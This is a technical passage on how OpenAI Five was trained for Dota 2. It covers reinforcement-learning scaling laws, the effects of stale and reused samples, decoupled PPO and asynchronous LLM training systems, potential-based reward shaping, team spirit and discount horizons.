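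Experience grew 4.5 times while compute grew eight times, so each year of play took more computation than before. The larger network that OpenAI adopted in late August 2018 probably explains most of this increase. The two versions therefore differed in network size as well as length of training.

Many other things changed as well. OpenAI's *The International 2018 results* listed bug fixes and the removal of the remaining hand-written logic, along with more training, as work still needed. OpenAI later gave the policy control of buyback, the option to pay for a dead hero's immediate return. The 2018 and 2019 matches used different editions of the game and had different opponents, and teams drafted their heroes in 2019 instead of playing preset ones as in 2018. The 99.9% figure also favours the newer version of OpenAI Five, because OpenAI measured it on the newer edition of the game.

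OpenAI did not train the August 2018 system for eight times as long with everything else unchanged. More training probably helped, but the closest available evidence suggests that the other changes also played a large role. Rerun, which had the final code and game from the start, needed only 150 petaflop/s-days to beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games, compared with the roughly 100 that make up an eighth of OpenAI Five's final total.

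### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

In 2018, OpenAI had no formula for predicting how much eight times the compute would improve performance. Researchers have had such formulas, called scaling laws, for language models since 2020. They fit a curve to the results of many small training runs and extend it to larger ones. Reinforcement learning is harder to describe this way because scores don't rise evenly with skill. In a shooting game, going from 5 points to 10 may take a much larger gain in skill than going from 15 to 20.

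Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, avoided this problem by measuring an agent's skill as the least compute that any network in the same family needs to reach its score. They called this quantity intrinsic performance, *I*, and found that it follows

$$\frac{1}{I^{c}} = \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a} + \left(\frac{E_0}{E}\right)^{b}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *E* is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each task. The first term limits an agent whose network is too small, and the second limits one that has played too little.

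One of Hilton and colleagues' tasks was one-against-one Dota 2, trained with PPO on up to 82.6 billion interactions. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.76, so with ten times the compute, the best network would be about 5.8 times as large and train on only 1.7 times as many interactions. Across their tasks, the exponent ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8. They warned against relying on the exact values, partly because they did not tune a separate learning-rate schedule for each compute budget. They considered it possible that careful measurement would give about 0.5 for every task, which would mean increasing network size and the number of interactions by the same factor.

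They also studied how the amount of data needed depends on the time horizon, the span over which the algorithm gives actions credit for later rewards. Their test task was recognizing handwritten digits, where each answer affects only its own reward, so crediting earlier answers for later rewards only adds noise. In theory, the variance of the gradient then grows roughly linearly with the horizon. Twice the variance requires twice the batch size, so the data needed should grow at the same rate, and in their experiments it mostly did. This helps explain why Dota 2 needed such large batches, although decisions in a real game are not independent like the answers in the digit task.

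Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, found the same tendency when they compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. A larger batch averages out noise, but it can't correct the errors that PPO's value network introduces. GRPO avoids those errors, but its estimates are noisier. PPO therefore tended to do better with small batches, and GRPO often caught up with large ones. In a simulated pendulum task with episodes of 5 steps, GRPO did better with a batch of only 4 episodes. With 200 steps, it needed about 65,000 episodes to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its value network, and it only tied with the other versions. Dota 2 games are about a hundred times longer than that, so if the trend continues, the value network was well worth using there.

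The best batch size may also follow a scaling law. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, with an algorithm related to PPO. The best batch size grew as compute to the power 0.39 in Starpilot and 0.26 in Craftax, so with ten times the compute it was about 2.5 times as large in Starpilot and 1.8 times as large in Craftax. They fitted these laws to small runs and tested them at ten times the compute, where the predicted settings scored within about 2% of the best they found.

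Zheng and colleagues could also predict skill when they measured it with Elo ratings, computed by comparing agents' scores on the same levels. At 100 times the compute used for the fit, the predicted ratings were about 80 points too high in both games. Average scores were much less predictable. The Elo result is encouraging for Dota 2, where OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a similar rating, but Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law holds for every task. At some budgets in Craftax, a smaller network did better than a larger one, apparently because the agents were giving up one skill to learn another.

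For language models, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting score, *C* is compute, *A* is the ceiling that the score approaches, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches raise the ceiling but slow early progress. A short trial can therefore favour a batch size that does worse in a long run. Berner and colleagues' one-week experiment carries the same risk, since it tested large batches early in training, when they help least.

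## Stale rollouts, reused samples and how to keep training data fresh

Rapid kept its optimizers busy by letting games continue while the network changed. By the time a sample reached an optimizer, the policy that produced it was out of date, so training was never fully on-policy. Optimizers could also use the same sample in more than one update. OpenAI's Dota 2 experiments showed that either effect could slow learning severely, though OpenAI had expected both to be minor.

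### How old data distorts an update

Suppose the policy gave a probability of 0.10 to a good move by a hero, and updates based on other samples raised that probability to 0.13 before this sample arrived. If PPO compares the current policy with the one that played the game, the ratio is 0.13/0.10 = 1.3, which is outside the clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. The objective is flat there, so the move contributes no gradient. If the sample had arrived immediately, the ratio would have been 1 and the move would have contributed its full gradient.

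The effect depends on the direction in which the probability has moved:

| Probability when played | Probability on arrival | Ratio | Effect if the action was good | Effect if the action was bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.3 | None | Lowers the probability |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.7 | Raises the probability | None |

Once probability ratios leave the clip range, PPO ignores samples that support the policy's recent changes but still learns from samples that oppose them, so old data tends to hold the policy near its earlier versions.

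The ratio also can't correct for differences between the situations the old and new policies reach. After the heroes learn not to walk alone into enemy territory, old rollouts still contain many such walks, and the optimizers spend part of each batch on them. Multiplying the ratios of all the earlier actions in a rollout would correct for this in principle, but *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a paper on language-model training, points out that such products can vary enormously over long rollouts. If every ratio is 1.01, the product over a 256-step segment is nearly 13.

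### What delay and reuse cost in Dota 2

Early in the Dota 2 project, each rollout machine played a whole game with one set of parameters before sending anything to the optimizers. A game could take up to two hours, so some data was several hours and thousands of gradient steps old when it arrived. Berner and colleagues found that gradients from such data were "often useless or destructive". The team switched to sending short segments, which removed most of the delay, and then measured how much the remaining delay affected training.

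The Dota 2 team had expected stale data to matter little, because their batches were enormous and their learning rate was small. To test this, they made the rollout machines put finished segments into a queue instead of sending them immediately. The measured staleness rose predictably with the length of the queue. They kept everything else the same as in the baseline of their batch-size experiment.

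Making the training data about 8 versions staler slowed learning markedly. Eight versions are 256 gradient steps, or only a few minutes in a project that lasted months.

To test sample reuse, Berner and colleagues kept the optimizers unchanged and cut the number of rollout CPUs and forward-pass GPUs to a half, a quarter and an eighth. Using each sample two to three times roughly halved the speed of learning. With an eighth of the rollout machines, each sample was used about 6.3 times, and the agent stalled below a TrueSkill rating of 75, compared with 105 for OpenAI's hand-written bot.

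At a sample reuse of 2, the optimizers receive half as much new play per version. If the run then needs twice as many versions, it consumes as much play as the baseline, so the reuse has gained almost nothing. Part of the slowdown may come from less varied samples, because fewer rollout machines also meant fewer games in progress at once.

Berner and colleagues also doubled the number of rollout machines, which lowered reuse to 0.57. After about 5,000 versions, this run led all the others, including the baseline with a reuse of about 1. The gain was small compared with the losses from high reuse, and doubling the CPUs and forward-pass GPUs would have added roughly 60% to the cost of training OpenAI Five.

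Throwing away data helped because the optimizers drew samples from their buffers at random, so a reuse of 1 was only an average. If a buffer discards its oldest samples first, about 37% of samples leave without entering an update, a similar share enter one, and the remaining quarter enter two or more. Collecting more data than the optimizers can use makes repeats rarer.

However, waiting for perfectly fresh data slowed training overall. OpenAI's synchronous system, with a staleness of 0, learned no faster per version than the asynchronous one and took nearly three times as long in real time. Rerun's timings suggest that the wait for data caused the slowdown. Its optimizers needed about 67 seconds for each version, and new data took one to two minutes to arrive, so doing one after the other would take roughly two to three times as long as doing both at once.

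These experiments suggest that a staleness of about one version did almost no harm and that the damage began between one and eight versions. The results apply only to early training, when the policy was changing quickly. The learning rate in these runs was 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, and Rerun later reduced it to a tenth of that. Each late version therefore changed the network less, so the same staleness may have done less harm.

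### Settings for the final system

OpenAI aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1 and a sample reuse of about 1. The table lists the settings that kept the data fresh and some checks based on the experiments.

| Quantity | Setting in the final Dota 2 system | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Segment length | 256 decisions, sent about once a minute | Segments should be short enough to arrive fresh but much longer than the 20 or so steps over which GAE looks ahead |
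| Publishing parameters | Every 32 gradient steps | Every forward-pass GPU should be loading the newest version |
| Staleness | Target of 0 to 1 versions | If it rises, look for slow downloads, long queues or an oversized buffer |
| Sample reuse | Target of about 1 (1.0 to 1.1 in Rerun) | If it rises, add rollout machines or repair those that have failed |

The sample buffers add to staleness. At a sample reuse of 1, a full buffer of 4,096 samples is replaced in about 34 updates, slightly longer than one policy version lasts. A larger buffer would mix samples from more games, but the samples would be older.

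Average staleness can hide a serious fault. If 5% of the forward-pass GPUs stop loading new parameters, their data grows steadily older while the average barely moves at first. Recording the whole distribution of staleness is therefore useful. So is recording the share of samples whose ratio is already outside the clip range when an optimizer first draws them. A rise in that share would directly reveal the problem in the example above, where the good move was lost before the optimizer had learned anything from it.

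When reuse is above 1, adding CPUs and forward-pass GPUs is often the cheapest way to speed up training, because the existing optimizers can process more new data. When reuse is below 1, the same purchase brings only the small gain Berner and colleagues measured.

They also suggested looking for optimization methods that cope better with old data. OpenAI researchers published one less than two years later.

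### Separating the two roles of the old policy

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, observed that PPO uses the old policy for two purposes. The first is to correct for data that a different policy produced, which requires the probabilities of the policy that collected the data. They called this the behaviour policy. The second is to limit how fast the policy changes, by clipping relative to a recent policy. They called this the proximal policy, and it doesn't have to be the one that collected the data. Ordinary PPO uses the same policy for both, so as the data gets older, the proximal policy does too.

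Their decoupled objective separates the two:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{behav}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

When the proximal and behaviour policies are the same, the fraction in front equals 1 and the formula becomes ordinary PPO.

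In the earlier example, the behaviour policy gave the good move a probability of 0.10. If the proximal policy is the one in place when the sample arrives, it gives that move 0.13. The ratio ρ therefore starts at 1, inside the clip range, and the sample gets a weight of 0.13/0.10 = 1.3. Training can raise the probability to 0.156 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further.

To test the idea, Hilton and colleagues trained agents on the 16 video games of Procgen, a benchmark whose levels a program generates. They held each batch of data in a buffer for a fixed number of iterations, where an iteration was one round of collecting 65,536 steps and training on them. Then they compared three objectives:

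| Policy used to correct for old data | Policy used to anchor the clip range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recent policy | Recent policy | Very unstable, even with slightly old data |
| Behaviour policy | Behaviour policy | Slower learning with slightly old data, but more stable with very old data |
| Behaviour policy | Recent policy | Little loss until the data was about 8 iterations old |

The first version fails because it treats old data as if the recent policy had produced it. The second slows the policy's progress by keeping it close to an old policy. With the decoupled objective, agents could learn from data more than 500,000 steps old. This figure can't be compared directly with the 8 versions in Dota 2, where the optimizers processed about 3.9 million time steps per version even in the small-scale tests.

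Hilton and colleagues developed the objective to make PPO less sensitive to batch size. In ordinary PPO, collecting smaller batches between rounds of training also makes the anchor more recent, which allows the policy to change faster. They fixed this by using a moving average of the network's parameters as the anchor and adjusting how far back the average reached. They also divided Adam's learning rate by the square root of the factor by which they reduced the batch size. With these and a few smaller changes, phasic policy gradient, a related algorithm, performed almost as well with one copy of each game as with 256. The final scores differed by 0.052 on a normalized scale.

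### Asynchronous training of language models

Language-model training has a similar problem. Each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and a rollout is a complete answer or, for a model working as an agent, an entire task, including any tool use. Some answers are many times longer than others, so a synchronous system leaves most of its GPUs idle until the last few answers are finished.

In *AReaL*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) let generation and training run at the same time, as OpenAI had done for Dota 2. When new parameters are ready, their system interrupts answers in progress, loads the parameters and continues the same answers. A single answer can therefore contain text from several policies. To limit staleness, the system starts a new answer only if

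$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_r - 1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

where *N*<sub>r</sub> is the number of answers generated so far, including the new one, *B* is the number per training batch, *i* is the current version and η is the greatest staleness allowed. With batches of 100 answers, version 10 and a limit of 4, the system can generate up to 1,500 answers in total before it has to wait for another version. Each answer enters training only once.

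Fu and colleagues adopted the decoupled objective, using the model just before each training step as the anchor. A moving average would have been too expensive for models of this size. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics for 250 steps and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination:

| Maximum staleness | Score with ordinary PPO | Score with the decoupled objective |
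|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | Not applicable |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| Unlimited | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Ordinary PPO did much worse once staleness reached 4, while the decoupled objective lost little up to 8. Fu and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences mean little, and the especially poor result at 4 may be due to chance. The overall pattern is still convincing because the decoupled objective did better at every level of staleness, and better or about equally well on three other mathematics tests.

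The speedup was similar to that in Dota 2. The asynchronous system trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in 14.8 hours, while its synchronous version took 41.0 hours, and the two resulting models scored almost the same. For a 32-billion-parameter model, training time fell from 51.1 hours to 31.1.

In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) also updated the model while it was still writing answers, after every optimizer step. The beginning of a long answer may then come from a model many updates old, and the end from a nearly current one. OpenAI Five's games also mixed model versions, because its forward-pass GPUs loaded new parameters during play.

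Because a single age no longer describes such an answer, Piché and colleagues monitored the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is the ratio between the current and old probabilities for sample *i*, and *N* is the number of samples. On-policy data gives a value of 1. If half the ratios are 0.5 and half are 1.5, the value is 0.8, so 1,000 old samples are worth about as much as 800 fresh ones. This value measures how much the policy has changed, whereas staleness only counts the updates between the old and current policies.

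In one run of Piché and colleagues' system, with 1,024 answers per batch, some tokens were about 50 updates old. Yet the effective sample size was similar to that of a conventional system that generates enough answers for 8 updates and then trains on them. The conventional system became unstable with 32 updates per round and failed with 64. Piché and colleagues estimated that their system learned about twice as fast as the 32-update version. The factor of two is approximate because they simulated the conventional system's speed instead of running a fully optimized one.

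*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* supports the same design. It reports that updating models mid-answer reached a similar final score to generating and training in rounds, but with less compute. Results were best when training could run at most 8 steps ahead of generation.

By 2026, asynchronous training had become common for models that work as agents, whose rollouts vary even more in length. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that could use up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for running the model. OpenAI Five had divided its GPUs about equally between the two tasks. The newer system processed more than 80 million rollouts across twelve training jobs.

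### How newer systems handle old data

Many systems limit how stale a rollout can be and discard anything older. *K2-Horizon* (2026) sets the maximum staleness at 5 and drops an entire rollout if even one token exceeds it. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) discards rollouts that span too many policies. These rules are simple, but they waste computation and remove long rollouts more often than short ones. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less strict rule that keeps a rollout if a large enough share of its tokens is fresh and trains only on the part that is not stale. The report also describes a correction for the bias that arises because short rollouts finish first and would otherwise fill the early batches.

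A rollout can become stale while the model is still writing it or while it waits in storage. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes a method that counts the full waiting time but adjusts the writing time according to how much the policy has changed, so that it doesn't reject a long answer merely because it took a long time to write.

Developers also limit how much influence old samples have. *K2-Horizon* caps the probability ratio at 2, and Piché and colleagues capped it at 5, so that a few tokens can't dominate an update. *GLM-5* (2026) compares the current model directly with the probabilities recorded during generation, which avoids storing old copies of the model. *Solar Open 2* does the same but excludes tokens outside the allowed range. Both go back to using one policy for the correction and the anchor, which Hilton and colleagues had found restrictive for slightly old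 data. *Stale but Stable* (2026) narrows the clip range as data gets older. Researchers don't yet agree on whether old data calls for a looser or a tighter limit.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested an extreme case of sample reuse by training on a large set of generated answers for 1,024 updates before generating more. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removed a growing share of the tokens and the model stopped improving early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

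The collapse came from answers that had scored worse than others to the same prompt. Training had made some of their tokens extremely unlikely, with ratios below about 0.0001. Excluding the text after those tokens from training helped, while excluding the tokens themselves did not. The current model would almost never have reached that point in the answer, but the later tokens had normal ratios, so clipping did not remove them. Neither ordinary clipping nor the decoupled objective corrects this, which is the same problem of outdated situations.

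Tian and colleagues therefore dropped any low-scoring answer that contained such a token. With this rule and the wide clip range, their method matched or beat standard GRPO's average accuracy on four of five models and cut total training time by a factor of 1.53 on average. It needed only four rounds of generation for 4,096 updates.

### Why the tolerable delay differs

Language models seem far less sensitive to staleness than OpenAI Five, partly because the units differ. The 8 versions that slowed learning in Dota 2 were 256 updates, while Piché and colleagues' oldest tokens were only about 50 updates old. A version in *AReaL* also covers several updates, but 8 of its versions are not the same amount of training as 8 in Dota 2.

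The learning rate matters as well. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using no special correction for old data. They varied the learning rate and the number of updates between parameter transfers, and found that stability depended on the product of the two. In their main experiments, every run with a product of at most 1.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> stayed stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> or above collapsed. Doubling the number of updates between transfers therefore required halving the learning rate.

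The unstable runs collapsed after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> and lasted 320 updates at 10<sup>−7</sup>. Some improved for most of that time, so a team that lowers the learning rate and sees a short trial succeed may only have postponed the failure. Song and colleagues ran most settings once, and a larger Qwen model collapsed at a different time, so each system needs its own measurements.

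This result helps explain the Dota 2 findings. With Adam, an update typically changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate. Piché and colleagues used a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>, a fiftieth of the rate in OpenAI's staleness tests, so fifty of their updates could move a parameter about as far as one update in Dota 2. The networks are too different for an exact comparison, but the difference in learning rates is large enough to account for much of the apparent tolerance of stale data.

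Language models also start reinforcement learning after extensive training on text, and most of their token probabilities change little during it. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model with up to 16 updates per set of rollouts. A statistical check still accepted 80–95% of the tokens as effectively on-policy, although accuracy fell as the number of updates rose. OpenAI Five, by contrast, started from random parameters, and its staleness tests covered the period when it was changing fastest.

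The source of the reward may matter too. In mathematics, a checker marks an answer right or wrong, and that mark stays valid however old the answer is. In Dota 2, the advantages depended heavily on the value network's predictions. The opponents were copies of the changing policy, so old games contained outdated opponents as well as outdated moves. No experiment has separated these causes.

Even language models do not always tolerate staler data well. *RLAX* (2025) describes a system that accepted data up to 32 versions old. Allowing more staleness cut the average time per step from 75 to 45 seconds, and the model gained more reward per hour. But when the same team trained a smaller model on only 10 samples, high staleness slowed its progress and delayed its plateau.

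## Designing the rewards and the time horizon by hand

Fresh data is useful only if its rewards separate good actions from bad ones. The obvious reward in Dota 2 is for winning or losing, but it arrives only after about 20,000 decisions. OpenAI added smaller rewards during the game for things like earning gold and destroying towers, a technique called reward shaping. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change what the agent learns to do.

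### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a road with four positions and a goal worth 100 points at the end. Every move loses 1 point. If each forward move also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. Without discounting, going back and forth forever therefore earns more than reaching the goal.

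Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from *s* to *s*′ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

On Klassen's road, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move now loses 3. These cancel, so going back and forth loses 2 points overall, as it did before shaping.

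The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards cancel along any path. Over *n* steps, their discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, only −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) remains. The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. In any later state, shaping likewise subtracts that state's potential from the value of every action. If two actions are worth 10 and 8 in a state with a potential of 6, shaping makes them worth 4 and 2, so the better action is still better by 2.

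An action's true advantage doesn't change either, because shaping lowers both the action's value and the state's value by Φ(*s*). Shaping helps PPO only because the value network is imperfect. Klassen points out that if the potential equalled the best achievable return from each state, the value left to learn would be 0 everywhere. A rough guess at that return, such as one based on the distance to the goal, leaves the value network less to learn.

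According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that always preserves the best policies, if the designer assumes nothing about how actions change the state. Other kinds can still work well in a particular task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a study of a simulated running robot, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler shaping without this guarantee.

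### The Dota 2 reward

The OpenAI team wrote its Dota 2 reward at the start of the project, from members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. Berner and colleagues list 21 rewards and penalties, and the table shows the main ones. Creeps are the small computer-controlled soldiers that both teams fight, and a last hit is the blow that kills one.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
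|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5, depending on its position | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | +0.6 | The hero that gained it |
| Gaining 100 experience points | +0.2 | The hero that gained them |
| Losing or regaining all health | −2 or +2 | The hero concerned |
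| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that made the kill |
| Making a last hit | −0.16 | The hero that made it |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty of 0.6, but the killer is also rewarded for the gold and experience the kill brings. If it brings 300 gold and 200 experience points, the total reward is 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.6. The team used negative weights on kills and last hits to keep the total reward for each from becoming too large.

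Agents received two-thirds of the reward for a building in proportion to the damage done, and the rest when the building fell. Health counted for more when a hero had little left, so falling from full health to half reduced the reward by 0.56, while losing the other half reduced it by 1.44. OpenAI also divided all rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, so only their relative sizes mattered.

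OpenAI then subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. In its June 2018 announcement, OpenAI explained that the same policy controls both teams in self-play, so without this step it could raise its total reward by having both teams collect gold and avoid each other. With the subtraction, if a hero and its enemies each gain 1,000 gold, the hero earns 6 − 6 = 0.

Heroes also become much more powerful during a match, so the late game produces far more gold and kills than the early game. To stop training from concentrating on the late game, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

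$$0.6^{\,T/10\text{ minutes}}$$

where *T* is the time since the match began. After 30 minutes the factor is 0.216, so a barracks is worth 1.3 instead of 6, while a win is still worth 5. The balance therefore shifts towards winning as the match goes on.

Berner and colleagues write that they modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that the guarantees of such shaping do not apply. They don't explain why, but the reward's definition suggests several reasons. Heroes keep the reward for gold after they spend or lose the gold. A hero that earns 300 gold, loses 100 and earns 100 again gets credit for 400 while holding only 300, much as the bicycle got credit for covering the same ground twice. No final deduction cancels these rewards when the match ends, so two wins can earn different total rewards.

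The time factor also breaks the cancellation. A hero that lost health worth 1 point at the start of a match would get back only 0.6 points for regaining it ten minutes later. According to *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. However, their result would require the potential itself to shrink, whereas OpenAI shrank each reward as it arrived.

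### Team spirit

When one hero does something useful, its teammates should benefit too, but paying all five makes it harder to tell whose action helped. OpenAI controlled this trade-off with a number τ between 0 and 1, called team spirit:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here ρ<sub>i</sub> is the reward that hero *i* earned, ρ̄ is the team's average and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward used in training. Each hero keeps its own reward when team spirit is 0, and the team splits all rewards equally when it is 1.

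If a hero dies at the start of a match, the penalty is −1, so the team's average is −0.2. With a team spirit of 0.3, the hero receives 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.76. The table covers only the penalty for dying, not the lost health or the killer's gains.

| Team spirit | Hero that died | Each teammate | Each enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 0.3 | −0.76 | −0.06 | +0.20 |
| 1.0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 |

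The enemies gain 0.20 each because OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from theirs. Team spirit only redistributes the penalty within the losing side, whose total is −1 in every row.

At a team spirit of 1.0, a hero has as much reason to save a teammate as to save itself, which is what the team needs. But four-fifths of the reward from individual events then comes from what teammates did. If luck affects the five heroes independently, the variance of a hero's reward, relative to the squared effect of its own action, is five times as large as with a team spirit of 0. Measuring that effect equally well would take about five times as much data. The increase is only 3% at 0.3 and about 80% at 0.8, so most of it comes near the top of the range.

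Berner and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. They trained agents from scratch with different values of team spirit and found that 0 worked best until a TrueSkill of about 125. At 150 and 175, 0.5 gave the fastest learning. They expected 1.0 to be best later but did not test it. OpenAI Five's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. Rerun's had risen from 0.3 to 0.8 when it beat the final OpenAI Five, before a planned increase to 1.0, so full sharing wasn't necessary to reach that level.

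Rerun also had trouble with Divine Rapier, an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. As the agents started to use it, their rewards and TrueSkill fell. When OpenAI repeated the run without the item, the agents kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that OpenAI Five avoided this problem because the team introduced the item only after team spirit reached 1.0. A valuable item that passes between players may make individual rewards too variable for the value network to predict.

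### The time horizon

OpenAI also had to set the discount factor γ by hand. Berner and colleagues converted it into a time horizon:

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

In this formula, *T* is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is 0.133/0.0007 = 190 seconds, which OpenAI rounds to 180 because γ itself is rounded. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its full value. The half-life, which is the measure OpenAI quoted in 2018, is about 69% of the horizon, so a half-life of five minutes corresponds to a horizon of a little over seven minutes.

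Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, continued its training with several different horizons, and measured how often each new version beat the original. Win rates rose with longer horizons up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. They concluded that PPO could learn actions whose benefits come that much later.

A longer horizon also gives winning more weight relative to nearby rewards, which may be another reason for the higher win rates. Ten minutes before the end of a match, the 5 points for winning are worth 0.18 with a horizon of 3 minutes and 2.2 with a horizon of 12 minutes. The agent might have improved because its reward was closer to the real goal, even if it planned no further ahead than before. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the changed reward from the effect of longer planning.

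OpenAI's other evidence for long-term planning has a similar weakness. In its June 2018 announcement, OpenAI noted that the agents gave up gold to group together and attack towers, a common professional strategy. But in the published reward, destroying even the lowest-valued tower gives each hero as much reward as earning 375 gold. Agents could learn to attack towers for that reward without connecting a tower's destruction to a win half an hour later.

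Longer horizons also make learning noisier, and OpenAI started with short ones. OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds during training, and Rerun's grew from 180 to 360. Rerun surpassed OpenAI Five despite its shorter final horizon, and Berner and colleagues concluded that increasing the horizon from 360 to 840 seconds had not been important.

### Training on wins and losses alone

OpenAI also trained an agent whose only reward was for winning or losing, which required a much longer horizon. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away would count for less than a millionth of its value, so Berner and colleagues used a horizon of one hour (γ = 0.99996). They kept the baseline's other settings.

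Berner and colleagues were surprised that the agent reached a TrueSkill of 155 and consistently beat the hand-written bot, which rated about 100. The agent needed far more play than the baseline to reach a given skill. They saw that it was weaker at the start of a match and had learned to coordinate fights near the end, when actions are closest to the reward.

An earlier experiment in the one-against-one game gave a similar result. According to OpenAI, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly than usual and stopped improving for a while midway through training. It reached 70 on that game's separate TrueSkill scale, the level of a semi-professional, while the best agent with the shaped reward reached 90.

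Shaping was therefore not needed to learn competent play, but it saved a great deal of computation. It remains unknown whether an agent trained only on wins and losses could have matched the TrueSkill rating of 254 reached by the version that beat OG. If the attempt had taken ten times as much computation as Rerun, it would have used much more than the whole OpenAI Five run.

Shaping also had a drawback, because an agent can get better at winning without earning more shaped reward. A team member discovered such a case by accident. Early in the project, OpenAI chose team spirit at random from four values in each game and showed the agent the choice as a set of 128 learned numbers, with a different set for each value. The team soon dropped the idea, but its tools could not easily remove parameters from the network, so one set of 128 numbers stayed as a constant input.

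While investigating a failed change to the network, the team member replaced those numbers with zeros. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one. Other changes to the same numbers always made the agent worse, and Berner and colleagues do not know why zero was different. They believe that training did not find the improvement because it raised the win rate but left the shaped reward about the same.

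A 55% win rate corresponds to only about one TrueSkill point, so this loss was small. But PPO can't learn an improvement that doesn't raise the reward, however large the batch. If Berner and colleagues' explanation is right, there may have been other such improvements that nobody found.

### The robot hand's reward

The block task had a much simpler reward. At each step, Andrychowicz and colleagues rewarded the hand by the change in the block's distance from the target orientation:

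$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

Here *d*<sub>t</sub> is the angle, in radians, between the block's orientation and the target before the step, and *d*<sub>t+1</sub> is the angle after it. The reward also included +5 for reaching a target and −20 for dropping the block. An episode ended after a drop, after 50 successes in a row, or when the hand spent 8 seconds on one target without reaching it.

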